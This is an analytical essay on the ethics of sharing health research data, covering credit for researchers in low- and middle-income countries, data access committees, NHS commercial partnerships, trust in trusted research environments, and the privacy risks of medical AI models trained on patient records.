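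In *Perceived Benefits, Harms, and Views About How to Share Data Responsibly* (Cheah, Tangseefa and colleagues, 2015), a senior researcher in Thailand said that his group had sent a data set to a health ministry in the region. The ministry passed it to a Western agency, whose manuscript credited the ministry and the agency's own people but nobody who had collected the data. He and his colleagues had to write and ask for credit.

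It is less obvious that the Harvard team in the Kenyan example does anything wrong. The patients gave their data to help improve treatment, and an analysis published two years earlier may help them sooner. Several researchers in Thailand and Vietnam said the data came from the patients and were not the investigators' property. On that view, the local team has no right to keep others from using the data merely because it did the work.

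The stronger argument for the local team is that papers bring grants, and a team that loses papers to other researchers may not survive to run another study. Research on diseases that matter mainly in Kenya depends heavily on having researchers there. One of the British researchers at Kilifi therefore called it a very short-term strategy to have top people in the United States analyse all the data. The five-country project did not test this prediction about careers and institutions. It is plausible enough to justify a short delay in sharing data, but hardly an indefinite one.

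How long the delay should be depends on how urgently people need the result. Nine months makes little difference to a genetic study that may contribute to a vaccine in twenty years. For drug-resistant malaria or an Ebola outbreak, the same delay could lead to deaths, and a senior researcher in Thailand thought that teams should then share their data even before publication. Health authorities can act on data without writing a paper, so MalariaGEN's option of releasing data at once while reserving certain topics would let a ministry change its treatment policy immediately and still let the local team publish on those topics first. The reservation is hard to enforce because the local team has little power over a foreign group that publishes anyway. Journals and funders have more power, and could refuse to reward groups that do this.

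Delaying data sharing does not by itself help a team without a statistician, and some Kenyan researchers admitted that colleagues overestimate how much of their own data they will analyse. Joint analysis seems better for both sides. The local team learns new methods, and the foreign team learns, for instance, that a strike at the hospital caused a strange gap in the records. But requiring collaboration can give the original team a veto. Several Vietnamese researchers wanted authorship, or at least the right to review a paper before publication, and some said they worried that outsiders would find mistakes in their work. Merson and colleagues acknowledge that such a right could prevent the publication of corrections. Anyone who wants to check a published result should therefore be able to get the data behind it without the original team's agreement.

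Open access can also benefit researchers in poor countries. One of the researchers in Thailand predicted that managed access would favour applicants who already knew the funder's procedures, so Americans would find it easiest to get data from an American funder. Open access avoids this barrier because anyone can download the data. Cheah and colleagues also describe how researchers who pooled data on a malaria drug discovered that children had been getting too low a dose, which led to a new recommendation. Pooling data is harder if every team negotiates its own terms.

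For most data, the fairest arrangement seems to be a short fixed delay with paid help for the local team, and immediate release when a public health decision depends on them. The value of this arrangement depends partly on who uses the data. Hate and colleagues had expected their 22 interviewees in India to know about data sharing, but only eight were familiar with how it worked in practice and none had used another researcher's data set. A senior researcher in Kenya wondered whether, after five years of effort, the only user would be "some bloke in the north of Seattle". If users are that few, much of the money spent on preparing data would do more good elsewhere.

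### Who should control access

The project led to a free online course on the ethics of data sharing for researchers and ethics committees. Phaik Yeong Cheah, who led the Thai study, later wrote *Data Access Committees* with Piasecki (2020). They argue that access committees should promote sharing as well as protect people. In their view, a committee should grant access whenever a project has even a little social value and a low risk of foreseeable harm. It could attach conditions, such as a delay, credit for the original team or a plan for benefit sharing.

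Cheah and Piasecki don't want these committees to copy research ethics committees, which in their view tend to treat applicants as a danger. They also prefer a committee inside the institution that holds the data to an independent one like MalariaGEN's, because institutions will share more readily if they keep the final say. That is probably true, but an internal committee gives control to people who may gain by refusing access. Cheah and Piasecki recognise the risk of data hoarding and recommend adding independent members. Letting rejected applicants appeal to an outside body would also help.

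Later research in Thailand suggests that participants and researchers worry about different things. In *Challenges arising when seeking broad consent for health research data sharing* (2018), most of the clinical trial participants were happy to share their data if society might benefit and sharing caused them no harm or inconvenience. Thai researchers surveyed for *Issues and Challenges Associated with Data-Sharing in LMICs* (2020) rated it very important that later users credit the people who produced the data. A committee of only researchers might therefore focus on authorship and neglect harm to communities.

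Older consent still limits what researchers can release. *Aberrant one-carbon metabolism and ancestral genetics underlie edematous severe acute malnutrition* (2026) uses data from people in Malawi and Jamaica whose consent did not explicitly allow open release of their genomes. The investigators therefore review each request for the data, involve local ethics bodies where appropriate, and aim to answer within eight weeks. This protects participants, but it also means the investigators decide on requests from potential competitors.

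### Patient data as a source of national wealth

In MalariaGEN and the five-country project, the people who supplied the data often lived in different countries from those best placed to profit from it. The NHS looks like an easier case, because the people in its records are also its patients. If a company pays the NHS for access to data, or sells it the resulting product at a discount, the benefit goes to roughly the same people whose data the company used.

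Angeliki Kerasidou and Charalampia Kerasidou (2023), in *Data-driven research and healthcare*, argue that this leaves out an important cost. Successive British governments have pursued a "health and wealth" agenda, in which research on NHS data should improve care and also help the economy grow. Kerasidou and Kerasidou think this changes the kind of institution the NHS is. People know it as a service that looks after them when they are ill. If it must also create wealth from their records, it is no longer clear what public good it exists to provide. Kerasidou and Kerasidou connect this to the public's unease about companies using NHS data. They call for a study of the change's costs as well as its benefits, and for an open public discussion of which values the NHS should promote.

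There is still a strong case for working with companies. Universities can discover that a pattern in heart scans predicts a stroke, but a company is usually needed to turn the discovery into a product that hospitals can safely use. Refusing access can also harm patients. *Giving something back*, a review of public attitudes in the United Kingdom and Ireland, sets out the argument that people may suffer when researchers leave useful records unused. One senior researcher in Thailand thought scientists should get over their reluctance to share with "those who have a lot of money" if doing so might lead to a new drug.

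Kerasidou and Kerasidou object to a change in the NHS's purpose. Their objection cannot rest on profit alone, because the NHS has bought drugs and equipment from private firms throughout its history. A change in purpose could affect how the NHS uses its staff. Suppose a company offers a large fee to develop a sleep-tracking app, while a university with no money wants the same staff to prepare records for a study of a rare childhood disease. A service that exists to provide care has good reason to help the university first, but if it must also raise income, it has a reason to choose the app.

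The NHS could reduce this conflict by having one body approve projects for their value to patients, without knowing the fee, and another negotiate the price afterwards. Publishing the terms would also help. *Stakeholders’ perceptions of personal health data sharing* (2024), a review of earlier research, cites a British study in which 76% of participants were willing to share data without explicit consent, but it found a strong desire for openness, particularly about commercial use. Separating approval from price would not settle the larger question Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise, because ministers would still decide how much of the health budget to spend on making records attractive to industry.

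## Trust, reliance and confidence, from patient records to machine learning

Several Ethox researchers think trust is often the wrong thing to ask for when patients object to companies using their records. Ministers and research bodies usually respond to these objections by saying they must win back the public's trust. Graham's *Data for sale* (2021) defines some terms that the researchers' argument depends on.

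Suppose a woman has to get to a hospital appointment. If she drives her old car, she relies on it, meaning she acts as though it will start. If it doesn't, she will be annoyed, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed. If she takes a licensed taxi, she has confidence. She knows nothing about the driver's character, but she has some assurance because the driver could lose the licence for cheating her. If her brother promises to drive her, she trusts him, because she believes he cares about her or will keep his word. If he forgets, she may well feel betrayed. She could be wrong about whether he is trustworthy, because that depends on whether he really has the skill and motives she credits him with.

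The distinction between reliance and confidence is fine, and Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, criticise Graham for not drawing it clearly. The difference seems to be that the taxi passenger can complain to someone who can impose a penalty. Other Ethox authors use "reliance" for dependence that contracts and laws support, which Graham would call confidence. Much of the apparent disagreement between their papers is only this difference in vocabulary.

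### A paper written with the public

In 2020 Mark Sheehan and the ethicist Phoebe Friesen published a paper on trust and patient data with eight members of the public as co-authors. One of the eight, Lawrence, describes the process in *Sharing Patient Data for Research*. Eleven people answered an advertisement in the local press and met on two successive weekends. Specialists from Oxford's hospitals and university gave them the background, and the two ethicists led the discussions. The aim was to produce an argument together rather than to survey opinions.

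The group began from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that institutions misunderstand trust when they try to create it through ever more regulation and control. Trusting someone means giving up some control, so a demand for guarantees may be a sign that people are not prepared to trust. The group concluded that patients can trust clinicians, whose values matter because they have to use judgement in uncertain cases. For routine functions such as computer systems and data security, the NHS should instead ensure reliability through standards and checks. The group thought the same approach should apply to companies, because their commercial interests can conflict with patients' interests.

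Lawrence found some of this surprising, even counter-intuitive. His example of well-placed trust is the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person in each health organisation who decides, case by case, whether a use of confidential information is proper. He adds that some people will never feel able to trust the NHS, however trustworthy it is, and that policy should allow for them.

Eleven volunteers from around one city, guided by two ethicists, can't establish what the public thinks, so the paper's case depends on its argument. That argument is convincing about doctors and databases but less so about medical researchers, whom Lawrence groups with clinicians. A researcher who has never met the patient does not have a doctor's relationship with her or duty to her, and has a career that depends on getting the data.

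### Why Graham would not trust companies

Graham argues that a patient can't know which of a company's researchers will handle her record, or whether they will act on their own or follow policy, so if she is to trust anyone, it would have to be the company itself. But a company has commitments to its shareholders that may override any commitment to her. Graham accepts that some companies give social benefit the same weight as profit, but he thinks most do not. The patient has little chance of checking their motives, and she may never learn which companies have her data. A company that means well can also be wrong about what is good for patients, as developers of discriminatory algorithms have been.

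He also thinks trust has little value of its own here. People want friends they can trust partly because trust is part of friendship. They want a company to provide a useful product and not misuse their records, and if it does, its motives matter much less.

Reliance alone would be too weak, because a company could reliably misuse data. People also blame a company that misuses their records and want it punished, which they wouldn't do if they had only predicted its behaviour wrongly. Graham therefore wants a system of rules and penalties that makes good behaviour predictable whatever the company's motives. Each company would sign an agreement stating the purpose, the data, the people with access and the security measures. Auditors would check compliance regularly and publish the results. A company that broke the terms would lose access until it complied, or permanently, and might owe damages.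 Larger companies might face harsher penalties, since their misconduct could damage public confidence more.

Graham adds requirements for the system as a whole. Outsiders must be able to check the information it publishes. An independent monitor should judge what companies do with the data, because companies given a simple target, such as shorter waiting times, might meet it without improving anyone's health. The public should help to govern access, and the data should cover groups that medical records under-represent. The system also needs an agreed purpose. If society is simply trading data for new technology, companies could pursue whatever is most profitable within the rules. But if research is supposed to reflect shared goals, the rules might exclude profitable projects that do little for health.

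These conditions work only if they are enforced. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*, cite a report in the *BMJ* that hundreds of organisations, including universities and private companies, had breached agreements on sharing patient data, some with little or no consequence. By Graham's own test, such a system does not deserve confidence. The reported breaches by universities also suggest that he draws his boundary in the wrong place. Academics compete for publications and grants, and patients can't inspect their motives either. The UK Biobank listings of 2026 began with an approved project at a hospital. Audits and sanctions should apply to every outside user.

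Graham accepts that confidence does not remove the need for trust altogether. A rule might require companies to test an algorithm on data representative of the patients it will be used for. Nobody can specify in advance what counts as representative in every case, so someone has to interpret the rule. Graham gives this job to independent regulators whose motives match the public interest, and patients then have to trust them.

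### What the surveys asked

Graham cites two survey results as evidence of a sharp decline in support. In 2016, 59% of British respondents supported sharing their data with commercial companies conducting health research. In 2020, fewer than 25% were willing to share their anonymised medical data with a for-profit company. As he reports them, the first question mentions health research and the second mentions profit. Someone could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second without having changed their mind, so the figures don't establish whether support fell, or by how much.

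*Trust and trade* (Sagkriotis, 2026) cites more recent figures from NHS Digital, which reported in 2024 that 72% to 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep data secure. Trust in drug and technology companies was markedly lower. This was again a different question, since someone can trust the NHS to keep her records secure and still object to who is given access to them. Still, the pattern fits Kerasidou and Kerasidou's view that trust in the NHS does not extend to its data sharing with companies.

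### Does a secure environment need trust?

In 2021, after the government announced its second plan to pool GP records, more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month. In *Trusted Research Environment*, Affleck, Westaway and colleagues (2022) recall that the government paused the plan and promised that researchers would use the records only inside a trusted research environment (TRE). The Goldacre review then presented TREs as a way to earn public trust.

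A researcher who uses a TRE analyses data on a remote desktop. She can see individual-level data but can't take them away. Before she can export a table or graph, staff check that it doesn't reveal anything about a particular person. People often compare this to a reference library, where visitors may read the books but not borrow them. Most guidance for TREs follows the "Five Safes", a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics that covers the people who get access, their projects, the data, the computing environment and the results that leave it.

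Graham, Milne and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and the Goldacre Review*, support trusted research environments (TREs) but think the name is wrong, because trust requires a chance of betrayal and a TRE exists to remove that chance. They imagine parents who hire a babysitter and then watch her all evening through hidden cameras. The parents get excellent evidence about the babysitter, but they are not trusting her. Similarly, a better bank vault makes customers' money safer without making the bank's managers more honest. If the vault opens only when several managers enter their codes, customers no longer need to trust any one of them.

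Graham and colleagues would rename Trusted Research Environments (TREs) "Secure Research Environments", because a person who hears the word "trusted" may assume that companies cannot use the environment, and feel betrayed on learning that they can. The word "secure" describes only what the technology can deliver.

In *Trusted research environments are definitely about trust* (2022), Affleck and colleagues replied that TREs deal with some risks but not with everything that worries people, and that TREs give people evidence for deciding whether to trust the bodies that hold their data. Making a TRE secure does not settle who may use it or what they may study. All four authors sat on the independent group that advised on releasing NHS data, so they knew how much judgement those decisions take, but they also had some interest in the view that such judgement deserves trust. They too disliked the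 name, and proposed "Controlled Access Data Environment", which describes the system without implying that people should trust it. They objected to "Secure Research Environment" because some of the work in these systems, such as audit, isn't research.

Edwin Jesudason, a rehabilitation doctor in Edinburgh, raised a different objection in *Verification and trust in healthcare* (2022). He argues that checking is itself uncertain, so it can't remove the uncertainty that trust requires, and somebody still has to trust the checkers. He also warns that a TRE may become too big to fail, and that its managers may then be less candid about its flaws to protect the "trusted" brand. UK Biobank's unchecked downloads of results support his first point.

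Graham and colleagues kept to their position in *TREs are still not about trust* (2023).

Much of this dispute is about words. Whether we say that safeguards build trust or replace it makes little difference to how anyone should run a TRE. Both sides want the controls, dislike the name, and accept that someone must decide which projects serve the public. Graham and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this decision might be a matter of trust, and Fitzsimmons, in *Why trusted research environments are not about trust*, a summary of their paper, grants that TREs may increase trust in the wider system.

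They do disagree about what the public can infer from safeguards. Graham and colleagues are right that a new vault doesn't make a bank more trustworthy. But a bank that buys a good vault before any theft gives its customers some evidence that it cares about their money, and a TRE could likewise give people a reason to trust the institution that runs it. The evidence is weak if the institution acted only because a million people had opted out.

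The other real issue is where to spend effort. Officials who treat public concern as a security problem will keep improving security, although many objections are about who gets access to the data. Affleck and colleagues are right about this, and the babysitter example doesn't count against them. Tava, Alves and Green (2025), in *Data Fairness in Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*, go further and argue that governance should also cover how fairly a TRE distributes the risks and benefits of using data. DARE UK, a national programme for these environments, still uses the older language, and its page *Build trust* calls trust the "cornerstone" of research on sensitive data.

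### Faces that help to diagnose disease

Some rare genetic diseases alter the face in ways that a specialist can recognise. Machine learning software, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, can recognise some of these diseases too. Developers train it on photographs of people already diagnosed. Because each disease is rare, they need photographs from many countries, and Christoffer Nellåker of the Big Data Institute helped to set up the Minerva Consortium to share them. The usual protection for health data doesn't work well here because a face identifies a person and many of the photographs are of children.

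Hallowell, Parker and Nellåker (2018), in *Big data phenotyping in rare diseases*, discuss three further problems. Faces differ with ancestry as well as disease, so software trained mostly on people of European descent may mistake one for the other. The software may also detect conditions nobody was looking for, such as hepatitis or alcohol abuse, leaving doctors to decide whether to tell the patient. And institutions that see commercial value in the photographs may keep them to themselves, which makes everyone's software worse. The paper recommends treating such data as public goods under new forms of regulation. That would help stop institutions from withholding photographs, but it would also make control of access more important, because parents who gave a child's photograph for diagnosis have not agreed to every use that might benefit the public.

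Hallowell, Kerasidou, Nellåker and two others then asked people in the field what would make them trust the software. In March and April 2019 they interviewed 20 of the 47 people they had invited. Eleven interviewees were clinical or paediatric geneticists and five worked in data science or computational biology. Most interviewees belonged to the Minerva Consortium.

Hallowell and colleagues found both relational trust, in the people who build or use the software, and epistemic trust, in the knowledge it produces, in their interviews. The interviewees expected patients to accept a result because their own doctor endorsed it. Doctors would come to accept the software through experience, as one doctor had with a stethoscope after nearly 40 years. Hospitals could run it alongside existing methods for a time, confirm its results with genetic tests, or put it through a clinical trial as they would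 a drug. Many interviewees distrusted large technology companies. One doctor avoided working with companies because families should feel that "my agenda is their child".

Interviewees disagreed about whether doctors need to understand how the software reaches its answers. A data scientist said that it might give a probability of 83.2% with no way to tell whether the nose or the eyes had determined the result. Another interviewee said, in effect, that experienced doctors can't always explain their diagnoses either. Newer software can be more transparent. *FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes 120 measurements from a photograph and reports how far each lies from the typical range, based on reference faces of diverse ancestry.

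The study can't establish what patients think, because Hallowell and colleagues interviewed only one spokesperson for a patient group and no patients as such. They acknowledge that people who build the software have a reason to present it as potentially trustworthy, and that doctors have a reason to say it will always need a doctor.

Making the doctor the guarantor also has a problem. One data scientist predicted that doctors would welcome the software when it agreed with them and might ignore it when it didn't. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a later experiment with dermatologists, found something similar. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. Patients get little benefit from accurate software if the doctor they trust rejects its correct advice.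 *MDEF-AI* (2026) describes a better aim, which is for doctors' confidence in the system to match its reliability, whether that means using it more or less.

### Reliance in medical AI

Even if patients need not trust the software directly, they still depend on the companies that make it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) argue that governments and companies should stop asking the public to trust medical AI. Angeliki Kerasidou was the only one of the four authors from Ethox. They point out that nobody can trust on request. A person who hears "trust me" either already trusts the speaker or wants to know why she should. Asking for trust also means asking people to accept that a company is free to let them down, although the public has repeatedly voiced doubts about companies and received few answers.

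Ethics codes don't solve this, because they are mostly voluntary. Medicine backs its ethical principles with professional duties and legal accountability, but AI development had little of either. *Before and beyond trust* cites legal scholars who found that English law seemed to protect technology companies while leaving doctors answerable for defects in the systems they chose to use. It therefore recommends reliance backed by enforceable law, so that companies behave well out of self-interest, including fear of penalties. Trust should not be the goal of policy, though it might grow later from a good record.

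Some of the paper's evidence is dated, such as its warnings from 2019 and 2020 that the hype about medical AI went beyond the science, but its argument about accountability doesn't depend on how well the software works. If anything, a more accurate system makes liability more pressing, since doctors will have more reason to follow it and less chance of noticing its rare mistakes.

An expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) kept the word "trust" for medical AI, defining it as giving a system discretionary power over a particular task. By this definition, a hospital that lets software decide which scans a radiologist reads first is trusting the software. The definition usefully draws attention to how much power the hospital has handed over. But software can't feel shame or pay damages, so the hospital still needs a person or company to hold responsible when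 the software fails.

### What a trained model can carry out of the room

A trained model is a file of numbers that developers have adjusted, over many examples, until the software gives good answers. The numbers can retain traces of the examples, though they are not a copy of them. In 2023, Kerasidou, Malone and two other researchers, none of them then at Ethox, published a paper that drew on a project about releasing such models from TREs. They explain that an outsider can sometimes work out from a model whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or even reconstruct part of the data. The risk grows if developers train the model so closely on its examples that it memorises them. A dishonest researcher could also hide records among the numbers.

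This weakens the comparison with a reference library. Staff can check a table of averages before it leaves the TRE, but they can't spot a patient's data by reading a model's numbers. Graham and colleagues argued that nobody needs to trust researchers in a TRE because misuse is impossible there. That is nearly true for tables, but it holds for models only if the TRE has good technical tests for traces of patient data or keeps the model inside, where hospitals may find it hard to use.

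A model also stays in use longer than a table. Its owner may combine it with other data or adapt it for a new purpose, and a later user may be able to identify people whom the first user could not. By then it may be unclear who is legally responsible, and lawyers disagree about whether a model can count as personal data. Kerasidou, Malone and their co-authors suggest repeating the ethical review when a model is released and at intervals afterwards. This is sensible, but a committee can do little about a model once it has been on a public website for anyone to download.

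### Foresight

Foresight, an AI model developed outside Ethox, is a hard case for all these ideas. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England to predict patients' future health. They worked inside NHS England's secure environment, under an approval for research on COVID-19. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told them GP records collected for pandemic research would be used to train an AI model, and NHS England paused the project.

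The doctors objected to who had decided on this use of the records, not to a theft, so the bank vault comparison is of little help here. Better security could not have resolved their complaint. Affleck and colleagues had described this kind of concern three years earlier.

Graham's idea of confidence works better, though it needs clearer rules than the project had. A GP can't tell from a permission for COVID-19 research whether it covers a model that learns from a patient's whole history and might later predict different diseases. Someone had to interpret the permission, and nobody asked the GPs who were legally responsible for the original records. A published rule on training models, with notice to GPs before the work began, would have let them object in time. The rule should also cover whether a model may ever leave the secure environment, since any traces of records in this model could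 come from almost anyone in England.
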